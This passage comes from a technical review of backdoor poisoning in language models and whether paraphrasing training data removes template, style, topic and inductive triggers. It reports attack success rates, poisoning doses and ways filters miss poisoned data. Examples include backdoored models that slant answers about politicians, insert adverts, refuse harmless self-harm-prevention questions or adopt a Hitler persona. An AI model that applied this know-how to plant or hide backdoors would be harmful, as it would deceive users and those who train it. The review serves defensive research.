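| BERT | Template | 98.2% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | Template | 93.6% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Template | 83.6% | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Template | 82.1% | 49.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Template and subjunctive | 99.7% | 91.7% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Template and subjunctive | 99.2% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
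| Llama-3.2-3B | Template and subjunctive | 99.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Conversion was the stronger defence against the template alone on BERT but the weaker one on all three chat models. The quality of the rewriting may explain this. Hou and colleagues appear to have used their fine-tuned language model for the conversion, which lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, compared with nearly 12 for SCPN. SCPN may have stopped the backdoor partly by damaging the sentences. Translation software may also change clause order more freely than it did in 2021, though neither team measured how many sentences kept the template.

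The subjunctive holds up better, and it also worked without the template, with success rates of 87% to 89% on SST-2. Hou and colleagues treat it as an abstract feature of grammar, like the template, but it often changes what a sentence claims. One original review credits a film with a "spirit of iconoclastic abandon". The poisoned version starts "If only it had the spirit of iconoclastic abandon", which means the film lacks it. A faithful paraphrase has to keep that regret, whatever its structure. The dual trigger therefore depends partly on meaning, so its resistance to rewording is weak evidence of how well syntax alone would resist. The similarity measure failed almost entirely to detect the reversal, giving the poisoned SST-2 reviews an average of 0.88.

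The attack also works outside classification. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of 52,000 instructions so that the original template made a model either insult the user or refuse to answer. It worked 87% to 96% of the time on Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, while a nonsense word worked only 42% to 49% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Kim and Lee suggest that a sentence pattern is easier for a model to detect than a single token. Some of these figures are inflated because the paraphrases were poor. One turned a question about a car's average speed into a statement with no request in it, and an unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33% of the paraphrased instructions.

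Several recent defences change the model rather than its training text. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, removed the attention heads (components that relate words to one another) that mattered least on clean data. On SST-2, the share of negative reviews that BERT called positive under the syntactic trigger fell from 41.7% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning the unpruned model with a higher learning rate gave 33.4%, so pruning added little. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 23.1% on Llama-3-8B with its own defence, against 41.2% with a test-time defence. The paper's template opens with an adverb, and its printed example uses "Maliciously", which a careful paraphraser would have good reason to keep.

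### What test-time results imply for training data

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have paraphrased a training set containing a syntactic trigger and then trained a model on the result. Halloran and Bhatt come closest, but none of their five attacks used a sentence structure as the trigger. The case for paraphrasing training text to defend against this kind of trigger therefore rests mostly on inference from results on test inputs.

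That inference is partly reasonable. If 91.6% of recast reviews still produced the attacker's label after translation, most of them probably kept the template or enough traces of it. The same translator would probably leave the trigger in most poisoned training sentences too.

A low success rate at test time is less informative, because a small share of poisoned examples left in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. If a rewriter removed the template from nine-tenths of the 1,384 poisoned reviews in the SST-2 training set, the other 138 would still make up 2% of the data. That might be enough, although a sentence structure is probably harder to learn than a nonsense word.

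The test-time studies also do not measure dilution, because none of them counted how many clean sentences acquire the template when a rewriter processes them. In another experiment that bears on this, Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT with templates that ranged from rare to common in the clean training data. The success rate on validation data fell only eight points, from 96.9% with the rarest template (found in 0.01% of sentences) to 88.9% with the most common (found in 32.2%).

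The heavy poisoning probably explains much of this. With 20% of the data poisoned, poisoned reviews made up about 44% of reviews with the most common template. Other patterns in SCPN's output may also have helped, since they appeared only in the poisoned sentences. If a defender rewrote the whole training set, clean and poisoned sentences would share the new rewriter's patterns, which would weaken this second signal.

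Dilution should work much better against a small attack. Suppose, as in the first film-review example, that the rewriter keeps the template in 60% of poisoned reviews and adds it to 10% of clean ones. If 20% of the 6,920 reviews were poisoned, about 80% of the reviews with the template would be labelled positive after rewriting. If 1% were poisoned, the figure would be 53%, and the template would be almost useless for predicting the label.

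## A writing style as the trigger

Several teams have used a whole writing style, such as that of the Bible, as a backdoor trigger. Researchers usually define style as habits of word choice and grammar, including sentence structure, that do not affect what a text says. A style has no single template that a parser could find or word that a filter could delete. But if the style adds nothing to the meaning, a paraphraser that writes in its own style should remove it.

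### From biblical reviews to machine prose

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced StyleBkd, the first attack to use a writing style as the trigger. The attack restyles training examples with STRAP, a program that combines two kinds of paraphraser. The first turns text in any style into neutral prose. The second is trained to turn neutral prose into one particular style, such as biblical prose.

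They gave the restyled examples the attacker's label and chose the amount of poison that gave the highest success rate while lowering accuracy by less than three points. With the Bible style, the attack succeeded between 90.2% and 98.0% of the time on film reviews, hate speech and news topics, for three small classifiers related to BERT. More recognisable styles tended to work better. BERT could tell biblical reviews from ordinary ones 94.7% of the time, and the Bible style's success rate on the film reviews of SST-2 was also 94.7%. For tweet-like reviews, the figures were 78.4% and 72.3%. They also trained the classifier to spot the poisoned examples, an extra task that someone who only supplies data couldn't add. Without this task, the Bible style still had a success rate of 92.2%.

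Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, also planted triggers with style-transfer models. They tested three styles on five model architectures and three security-related tasks.

Large language models then made the attack much more effective with little poisoned data. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduces LLMBkd, which uses GPT-3.5 to restyle text and keeps every label correct. On SST-2, with one poisoned review for every hundred clean ones, GPT-3.5's biblical-style reviews gave a success rate of 92.0% against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, compared with 19.1% for STRAP's. Subtler styles did worse at this dose, with GPT-3.5's imitation tweets reaching 26.1%.

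You et al. also found a flaw in the usual test data, SST-2. Its sentences lack capitals and have stray spaces around punctuation, whereas style-transfer models produce tidy text. A classifier could learn to detect this difference in formatting instead of the style, so they gave the poisoned reviews the same odd formatting as the clean ones. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before, so part of StyleBkd's original success on SST-2 may have come from capitalization and spacing.

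Another attack from 2023, BGMAttack, needs no named style. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT reword about 15% of the training texts and flipped their labels. The trigger was whatever distinguishes ChatGPT's prose from a person's. Against BERT, the attack had a success rate of 90.2% on SST-2, whose sentences average 19 words, and over 99% on three sets of longer product, business and film reviews. A round trip through Chinese in Google Translate, which defenders have used to remove triggers, also worked as a trigger, with success rates of 83.8% on SST-2 and about 98% on the longer reviews.

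All of these attacks targeted small classifiers, but the most recent test uses chat models. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to add a website advertisement to their answers when an instruction was written in the trigger style. They poisoned 20% of the training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, the Bible style worked in 50.5% to 92.5% of tests, depending on the model, while a nonsense word worked in at least 91.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the other five styles worked in more than 11% of tests.

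With a modified training objective, the Bible style reached 93% or more on all four models, and Shakespearean style rose from 11% to 94% on Llama-3.1-8B. Using this objective requires control of the training, which the attacker in this scenario has because it is the company that supplies the model. For an attacker who only contributes text, the lower figures without the modified objective apply. Wei and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing as a defence. The models they tested are also well behind the best of 2026.

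### How much of the success is the backdoor's

A classifier may misread a biblical film review even if nobody has poisoned it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, raised this objection in January 2022 and proposed a corrected measure, the attack success rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p)|

Here f_p is a model trained on the partly poisoned data, f_c is the same kind of model trained on the clean data, and T_p is a set of test inputs that all contain the trigger. The second term is the share of these inputs to which the clean model gives the attacker's label anyway. In the BERT results, the style attack looks much weaker than the other two kinds.

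| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | Film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Shakespearean style | Film reviews | 85.0% | 91.2% | 6.2 |
| Bible style | News topics | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Inserted nonsense word | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |

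On the hate-speech dataset the poison made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues decided that the attack didn't count as a backdoor there and left that dataset out of their tests of defences.

They give two reasons why clean models make so many of these mistakes. Some restyled sentences are unlike anything in the training data, including, by their count, 21.1% of the film reviews restyled as poetry. Others no longer fit their original label. For example, the style-transfer program turned one negative review into "this is the great work of polanski", which a classifier would be right to call positive.

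Subtracting the clean model's rate is clearly the right idea, but the difference has a ceiling that the table hides. If a clean model already gives the attacker's label to 80% of the inputs, no backdoor can add more than 20 points. A fairer comparison might divide the difference by the room available:

(ASR of poisoned model − ASR of clean model) / (1 − ASR of clean model)

By this measure, the Bible style captured 74% of the film reviews that remained to be captured, and the sentence structure captured 98%. On hate speech, the Bible style captured only 11%, so the objection holds there by either measure.

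The 80% also looks too high. In You and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a small amount of StyleBkd poison gave the attacker's label to only 19.1% of biblical film reviews. Gupta and colleagues' style attack reached only 31.5% on the same dataset. Both models were poisoned, so clean versions should have made even fewer such errors. The formatting and victim models differed, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points or more. Shen and colleagues' summary of the corrected values also repeats the Bible figures under every other style, evidently by mistake. The true correction for style triggers is probably large, but perhaps not as large as the table suggests.

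Shen and colleagues also built a defence, Trigger Breaker, which alters the training data in two ways. Shuffling puts the words of a training sentence in random order. Mixup averages the labels of two training examples and the vectors that represent them inside the model, so that a positive and a negative review become one example that is half positive. For BERT on film reviews, the two together cut the difference from 14.7 points to 2.1 for the Bible style, and from 72.7 to 17.7 for the sentence structure. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 90%.

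Shuffling alone brought the Bible style down to 3.1 points. This is odd because shuffling is nearly the opposite of paraphrasing, in that it keeps every archaic word but destroys the order. Either BERT relied more on biblical phrasing than on vocabulary, or a 15-point difference is too small and noisy to support such conclusions.

### Paraphrasing test inputs

The first real tests of paraphrasing against style triggers applied it to inputs. In *ParaFuzz*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase each input and compared the classifier's predictions before and after. As with the German round trip, a changed label marks the input as suspicious, because removing the trigger should restore the true label.

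How well paraphrasing works as a defense depends a lot on the instruction given to the paraphraser. The instruction has to get rid of a trigger the defender doesn't know while preserving the text's meaning. Yan and colleagues searched for such instructions by fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program tries many variations of an input to find ones that expose a fault. Their need for a search suggests that a plain request to paraphrase doesn't always remove the trigger.

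Yan and colleagues compared ParaFuzz with three older detectors on four datasets and four kinds of attack, including one with a style trigger. ParaFuzz had better precision (fewer false alarms) and better recall (fewer missed cases). They describe the older methods as depending on the trigger being a detachable piece of text. ONION deletes words one at a time and checks whether any deletion makes the sentence much more natural. STRIP replaces important words and measures how uncertain the model's prediction becomes, while RAP inserts an additional trigger and measures how far the output probability falls. A sentence in a biblical style already reads quite naturally, and it keeps that style when a few words are deleted or replaced.

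The measurement objection also applies to ParaFuzz. If an unpoisoned classifier mislabels a review written in biblical style but labels the plain paraphrase correctly, ParaFuzz would flag the review because the prediction changed, even though the model has no backdoor. This may not matter to someone guarding a classifier, since the original prediction was wrong anyway, but a high detection rate on restyled text doesn't prove that paraphrasing disabled a backdoor.

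In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues replaced each input with a paraphrase and measured how often the attack still succeeded. They paraphrased with ChatGPT and with GPT-2, a much smaller model they had trained to imitate ChatGPT's paraphrases of ten thousand sentences from the internet. A defender can run the small model locally, without sending private text to another company. The table gives attack success rates for StyleBkd with the Bible style.

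| Dataset | Classifier | No defence | ONION | ChatGPT paraphrase | GPT-2 paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | BERT | 89.7% | 84.5% | 37.1% | 65.7% |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 83.1% | 80.1% | 35.7% | 63.9% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 86.7% | 85.2% | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 89.3% | 63.6% | 74.9% |
| Hate speech | BERT | 90.1% | 89.7% | 36.3% | 57.7% |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 99.5% | 95.4% | 33.8% | 49.3% |

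ChatGPT's paraphrases weakened the style attack far more than ONION did, but much less than they weakened an attack triggered by a nonsense word, whose success rate fell from 100% to between 2.7% and 20.2%. The style attack was hardest to remove from the film reviews. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, SST-2, which consists mostly of sentence fragments whose style a paraphraser can't change much. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, by 1 to 11 points with ChatGPT.

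A clean model's error rate on the same paraphrases would be needed to tell how much of the remaining 34% to 64% is still due to the backdoor. The attacker's program, STRAP, damages meaning, and no paraphraser can restore an insult or a complaint that STRAP has removed. But the hate-speech results are hard to reconcile with the view that the poison did almost nothing there. Shen and colleagues' clean BERT gave the attacker's label to nearly 90% of the biblical hate speech. If most of those posts had lost their hateful content, ChatGPT could not have brought the rate down to 36%. At least half of the original successes must have depended on wording that a paraphrase can change, whether the classifier had learned that wording as a trigger or would have misclassified it without any poisoning.

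### What a neutral rewriter erases

These are all test-time results, and the case for paraphrasing training data still rests on argument, though a fairly good one. STRAP assumes that a paraphrase can strip a text of its style, and uses one as its first step for that purpose. A rewriter that turns every training review into plain modern prose should also remove the biblical style from the attacker's reviews.

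How well paraphrasing removes a style trigger depends on the instructions, because a paraphraser told to preserve the author's voice will try to keep a review in its biblical style. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their paraphraser tended to make everything formal, which can hurt accuracy on clean text. They suggest that a better one would preserve the original style, but that would make it a much worse defence against StyleBkd.

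The rewriter's default register also matters. If it writes formal prose by default, it will remove an informal trigger from poisoned examples. It may leave a legalistic trigger partly intact, but it will also make the clean examples more formal, which dilutes the trigger. Two of the six styles that Wei and colleagues tested, legal language and orderly step-by-step exposition, are close to how many chat models write by default. Paraphrasing into encyclopaedic prose would probably remove a Shakespearean trigger from the poisoned examples, but it might only dilute a legal one.

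Restyling a text can also change its content. STRAP turned a review that praised a "stunning lyrical work" into one about "a mighty work of the lord". A faithful paraphrase in plain English would still mention God, which is rare enough in film reviews to serve as a trigger. By contrast, GPT-3.5's biblical version of a lukewarm review begins "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion", and a plain paraphrase would leave nothing biblical. Better restyling tools therefore help an attacker hide the trigger and plant it with less poison, but they may also make it easier to erase with a neutral paraphrase, because less of the trigger is in the text's meaning.

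Even if paraphrasing erases the style completely, a payload in the labels or answers remains. StyleBkd's labels would still be false, and if a defender of the chat models rewrote only the instructions, a fifth of the answers would still contain the advertisement. LLMBkd's poisoned reviews have correct labels, so they would become ordinary training data.

### When the trigger is the rewriter's own style

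Machine prose is the one style that a rewriting model can't be expected to remove, because the model writes that way itself. If the defender uses the same model as the attacker, the text survival rate should be close to 100%. Any protection has to come from dilution. No experiment seems to have rewritten an entire training set poisoned in this way, so what follows is untested reasoning.

Suppose an attacker poisons a set of 10,000 film reviews, half of them negative, at BGMAttack's rate. The attacker has ChatGPT reword 1,500 negative reviews and labels them positive. The other 3,500 negative reviews are human-written and correctly labeled. The backdoor depends on what the classifier learns about machine-written negative reviews, which are all labeled positive at first. The defender then has ChatGPT reword some of the clean reviews.

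| Share of clean reviews reworded | Machine-written negative reviews labelled positive | Machine-written negative reviews labelled negative | Share labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 350 | 81% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,750 | 46% |
| 100% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 30% |

The backdoor loses its majority when the reworded clean negatives outnumber the poisoned ones, which in this example happens once the defender has reworded about 43% of the clean negatives. If the defender rewords everything, every review is in machine prose, so the style carries no information about the label. The wrong labels remain on 30% of the negative reviews, but a classifier that learns from content should still call most negative reviews negative. Poison at LLMBkd's level, 1% and correctly labelled, would leave no wrong labels.

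The closest experiment tests REACT, another defence by You and colleagues. After discovering an attack, the defender adds examples in the attacker's style but with other labels and retrains the model. One version of LLMBkd uses almost the same trigger as BGMAttack, because GPT-3.5 rewrites the text without being given a style. You and colleagues tested this version at 1% poison, selecting the examples that were hardest for a clean model, and then added eight REACT examples for every ten poisoned ones.

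| Dataset | No defence | REACT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| Abusive language (HSOL) | 85.4% | 20.6% |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 50.3% | 15.5% |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.1% | 32.7% |

This is direct evidence that putting the trigger into examples with other labels weakens the backdoor, even when there are fewer of these examples than poisoned ones. REACT requires the defender to have found the attack and identified its style. Rewording the whole dataset would supply many more such examples without that knowledge, but only if the rewriter's prose resembles the attacker's.

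Paraphrased clean reviews may not resemble the poisoned ones closely enough to hide the trigger. If the attacker and defender use different models, the two styles can still differ in ways a classifier can detect. Even if they use the same model, the poisoned reviews have gone through it twice and the clean ones once, and the second pass might leave a trace, such as even more formal vocabulary. The attacker's rewriter can also introduce errors that a second paraphrase will keep. In Li and colleagues' example, a customer complains that a ring isn't sterling silver, and translating the review into another language and back with one model turns this into a complaint that it isn't "British lean meat". Such errors vary too much to make a good trigger, but one that the rewriter made consistently could work.

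The same paraphrasing can do harm at test time. Suppose the defender trains on the poisoned data unchanged and paraphrases only the inputs, as in text laundering. The classifier has learned to label machine-written prose "positive", and the paraphraser turns every input into machine-written prose, so an honest negative review would set off the backdoor without the attacker doing anything. ParaFuzz would flag that review because paraphrasing changes its label from negative to positive. It would pass the attacker's input, which is machine-written before and after paraphrasing and so keeps its label. Jiang and colleagues tested only a nonsense word and the Bible style, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

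Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that such a backdoor can fire by accident. They tested poisoned chat models on customer-support tickets, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning. When the trigger was GPT-3.5's ordinary rewriting style, the models inserted the advertisement in 15.0% to 97.5% of their answers to tickets that nobody had restyled. With the Bible style as the trigger, the figure never exceeded 2.5%, but with the legal style it reached 73.5% in one model. Support tickets are often polite and tidy, which may make them similar enough to a chat model's prose to set off the GPT-3.5 trigger.

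If the defender has instead paraphrased all the training data, an attacker who sends machine-written text gets no special response. The drawback for ordinary users is that their writing is now unlike anything in the training set. The defender could paraphrase users' inputs too, which would be safe in this case because machine prose no longer predicts a label.

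## A topic or a fact as the trigger

A paraphrase can turn biblical prose into plain English, but it must keep the subject of the text. An attacker can therefore use a subject as the trigger, such as a politician, a company or a year. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls these triggers concept poisons and describes an early attack, from 2020, that blended concepts such as "waitress" into sentences with the attacker's label.

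### A hidden instruction about one subject

In virtual prompt injection, a model answers as if it had been given a hidden instruction whenever a chosen subject comes up. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions about the subject with slanted answers. The hidden instruction never appears in the data, so the model learns its effect from these examples.

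They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 26% with 26 poisoned examples, and to 40% with 52, or 0.1% of the data. Halloran and Bhatt quote the 40% figure next to an example about OpenAI, but it comes from the Biden test. The effect levelled off when about 1% of the data was poisoned, partly because some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leaves little room for criticism. The table gives the share of negative answers at that poisoning rate, along with the share for the most similar subject that the attacker had not chosen.

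| Chosen subject | Clean model | Poisoned model | Most similar other subject, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris, 0.0% to 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | DeepMind, 6.2% to 11.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | Euthanasia, 7.3% to 10.2% |

The slant can be mild. When asked about Biden's position on gun violence, one poisoned model listed much the same proposals as the clean model, then added that many critics found them inadequate. A faithful paraphrase of such an answer has to include both the mention of Biden and the criticism.

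The payload can still be a surface signal when the trigger is a topic. In another experiment, requests for Python code made the model insert a fixed, useless line into its programs. The line appeared in 39.6% of Python answers and 3.0% of Java answers. A rewriter that tidied the code might well delete the line but leave the request for Python.

### Benchmarks that replaced the topic with a phrase

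Later benchmarks often test a different attack under the same name. BackdoorLLM (Li et al.) replaces the topic with the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI", so the instruction can be about anything. In its tests of slanted tone, the phrase worked 13.8% to 81.7% of the time, depending on the model.

A paraphraser can drop a stray phrase like this without changing the request, but removing OpenAI from a question about how OpenAI trains its models would change the question. Halloran and Bhatt used the same phrase, so their average of 41.0% after paraphrasing is weak evidence about the original attack.

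Two benchmarks from 2026 do use the subject itself as the trigger. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) found that topic triggers were generally better than token triggers at producing negative bias, but neither kind produced positive bias well. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes backdoors that respond to a famous person with no added marker. One example prompt asks about Tesla's factories, and the model's answer attacks the company's owner, whom the prompt never names. Neither paper tests rewriting the training text. Das and colleagues study defences for models that have already been trained, and Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender never sees the training data.

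### Harmless facts with a broad effect

Virtual prompt injection puts the unwanted opinion into the training data, but Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that poisoning can work without it. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of facts, each harmless by itself, and the models changed their behaviour on unrelated questions.

In one experiment, the training answers were 208 outdated bird names from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century book *The Birds of America*. The trained model behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century in about 60% of its answers to questions unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on modern bird names did not have this effect.

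It is unclear whether a faithful paraphrase must keep these names. Audubon used "Brown Titlark" for the bird now called the American pipit, so a paraphrase that updates the name still refers to the same bird. Keeping the old names would preserve the signal, but modernising them would make the poisoned dataset very similar to the control.

In the experiment with dishes, each prompt gave a date and asked the model to choose a dish. The correct choice was an Israeli dish if the date was in 2027 and a dish from elsewhere if it was earlier. After this training, the model also gave Israel-centred answers to political questions when the date was in 2027. A faithful paraphrase has to keep both the year and the dish, but a rewriter may remove the date as irrelevant, as the rewriters in Mateos Salles and colleagues' experiment did with most stray dates. Without the dates, the examples would teach the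 model at most a mild general preference for Israeli dishes.

Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his liking for Wagner's music. No single answer identified him, but the fine-tuned model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers on other subjects too. They also made a version that behaved normally unless the prompt used a distinctive format. A paraphraser would keep the facts and probably remove the format, so the attacker would lose control over when the persona appears.

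In an inductive backdoor, the model works out both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. One model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The training data contained neither 1984 nor those goals, so the text survival rate has no meaning for this trigger.

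### Do names and facts survive by definition?

A perfect paraphraser keeps the meaning of a text, so by definition it keeps any trigger that depends only on that meaning.

Topic triggers are also hard to dilute. A rewriter may add a subordinate clause or a formal tone to thousands of clean examples, but it won't add mentions of Joe Biden to text about other subjects. Adding fair answers about the topic does weaken the attack. When Yan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data and added an equal number of fair answers about Biden, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%. With twice as many fair answers as poisoned ones, it was 13.0%. But a defender can't write fair answers for every subject an attacker might choose.

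Clean text on other subjects may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small poisoned set that fails to plant a backdoor on its own can plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model which feature distinguishes the poisoned ones.

Paraphrasing is most likely to help the defender when the rewriter changes the meaning. One rewriter lost about a third of Graf and colleagues' planted claims. A rewriter can generalise a name ("the president" for "Joe Biden"), omit a detail or soften an opinion. How much these changes matter depends on the trigger.

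Replacing one name for a person with another may do little to remove the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. They report success rates in the high nineties for two of the models. The phrases share words with the test name, so the models weren't relying purely on recognizing the person.

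The persona data can lose many details and still identify the person because the facts are redundant. Suppose the facts are independent and each fits one person in four, and so gives two bits of information. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, or 17 such facts. A rewriter could blur four-fifths of the 90 facts and still leave 18. The real facts are neither independent nor equally informative, but a model also has far fewer than eight billion well-known people to choose from.

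Softening an answer, by contrast, weakens the payload. If a rewriter deletes the sentence about Biden's critics, the poisoned example becomes a question about Biden with a fair answer, and clean examples like that reduce the effect of the poisoning. Nobody seems to have measured how often rewriters do this. Yan and colleagues considered going further and having a model write new answers to all the instructions, but they didn't test it because it might greatly change the quality of the data.

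### The one direct test

Only one published experiment seems to have paraphrased training data containing a topic trigger and then trained a model on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied developers who train on reworded test questions to raise their benchmark scores. The developers don't reword the questions as a defence, but the rewording could still remove a trigger.

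The researchers took 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and poisoned 5% of them so that the attacker's answer was always the first option. A model then paraphrased each question four times, and the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the results. They also measured how often each trigger survived paraphrasing by three commercial models.

| Trigger | Text survival rate | Attack success, original questions | Attack success, paraphrased questions |
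|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about AI | 99.6% to 100% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Option labels in brackets | 100% | 89.4% | 99.4% |
| Invisible characters | 0% to 0.8% | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Rare words | 0% | High | Not reported |

These survival rates are far higher than those for the stray names that Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted, presumably because the questions are about AI. All three paraphrasers also kept the bracketed labels, "(A)" instead of "A.", treating them as part of the format. This is an exception to the usual pattern, since the labels add nothing to the meaning.

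Topic triggers also worked on two other tasks. An attack meant to make models label tweets about AI "negative" succeeded every time after the training text was paraphrased, on both models tested. An attack meant to make models refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses succeeded 94.3% of the time on the smaller model after paraphrasing, compared with 87.3% without it.

Paraphrasing may therefore strengthen a backdoor. With 1% of the MMLU questions poisoned, the bracket trigger succeeded 56.2% of the time when the training set repeated each question four times, and more than 92% of the time when it contained four paraphrases of each instead. But *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), which uses facts that users mention about themselves as triggers, found that training on several wordings mainly helped the weakest triggers.

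Paraphrases also can't replace variety in subject matter. In the tweet experiment, the success rate was at least 99% with 100 different texts about AI, but stayed below 8% with 200 paraphrases of only 50 texts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 50 texts covered too narrow a range of AI topics for the model to recognise new ones.

This is strong evidence that a broad topic survives paraphrasing, but it comes from only one team, which used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and did a single training run for each setting. The payloads were labels, answer options and refusals, none of which depended on a subtle slant in the wording. The team also tried to teach models a negative attitude to AI by training on preferences between answers, but this worked only 7% to 30% of the time and they didn't combine it with paraphrasing. *Phantom Transfer* includes a paraphrased backdoor triggered by references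 to a politician, though its payload is a preference spread over many ordinary answers. Apparently nobody has tested paraphrased versions of the original virtual prompt injection data or the datasets of Betley and colleagues.

### Broad and precise triggers

A broad topic trigger, such as AI, is likely to survive paraphrasing because almost any version of the text will still be about AI. But a broad trigger also activates the poisoned behavior on many inputs that the attacker may not care about, which makes the poisoning easier to notice. For example, if a model has been poisoned to respond with hostility to questions about Biden, anyone who asks it a dozen such questions will probably see several hostile answers.

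Meaning-level triggers can also spread beyond what the attacker chose. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave when the prompt asked it to begin with "it looks like a duck". It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", which it had not seen in training. Yan and colleagues' attack spread much less, with only small changes for Kamala Harris and euthanasia.

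An attacker can make a trigger more precise by requiring several details at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses combinations of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, and longer combinations cause fewer false activations. But each added detail can be lost in paraphrasing. If each word independently survives 80% of the time, a five-word trigger survives intact in only 33% of the poisoned examples. The remaining examples contain part of the combination, so the model may learn a looser trigger than the attacker wanted.

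### Filters that read the text

A filter can also detect a trigger that a paraphraser can recognize. Alpaca contains only seven instructions that mention Biden, so anyone who counted names would notice 52 more. Added examples are harder to notice when their subject is already common in the dataset.

Filters can also examine the answers. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example for accuracy and discarded those with low scores. Of the 520 examples that attacked Biden, about 14 remained, and the poisoning largely failed. The filter was much worse at catching praise, probably because flattering answers look more like good answers than hostile ones do. About 106 of the 520 examples that favoured Biden remained, and because the filter discarded over 80% of the whole dataset, poisoned examples made up a slightly larger share of the data than before.

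Filters that look only for odd text don't help here. Wu and colleagues tested one that flags unnatural wording. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of the examples with topic triggers in the tweet and refusal tasks. The poisoned texts were more fluent than the clean ones.

Hughes and colleagues say that training data is easy to check for backdoors. That seems fair for a set of hostile answers about one politician, but much less so for the facts that Betley and colleagues used. A fondness for Wagner is harmless on its own, so a filter that checks one example at a time is unlikely to reject it. A filter that checks all 90 answers together might identify the person they describe, unless the attacker has scattered them through a much larger dataset. In the Terminator model's training data, a search for "1984" would find nothing.

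## False claims in web text rephrased for pre-training

A false claim on a web page needs no trigger, and a faithful paraphraser has to keep it when developers rephrase the page for pre-training. Graf and colleagues ran such claims and three other kinds of poison through a rewriter, in what seems to be the most direct published comparison of how well different signals survive paraphrasing.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

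Poison matters only if it reaches the training corpus, so they began by estimating how often it would. Their example was reader comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. The estimate multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They worked on archived pages and posted nothing on real sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies nearly all the documents in several open training corpora, 3.4% had comments. They replaced these comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools that produced an open corpus called Dolma 3. The poison survived text extraction 71.9% of the time. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and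 a quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, which makes 5.5% for the three together. Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.13% of all crawled pages. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%.)

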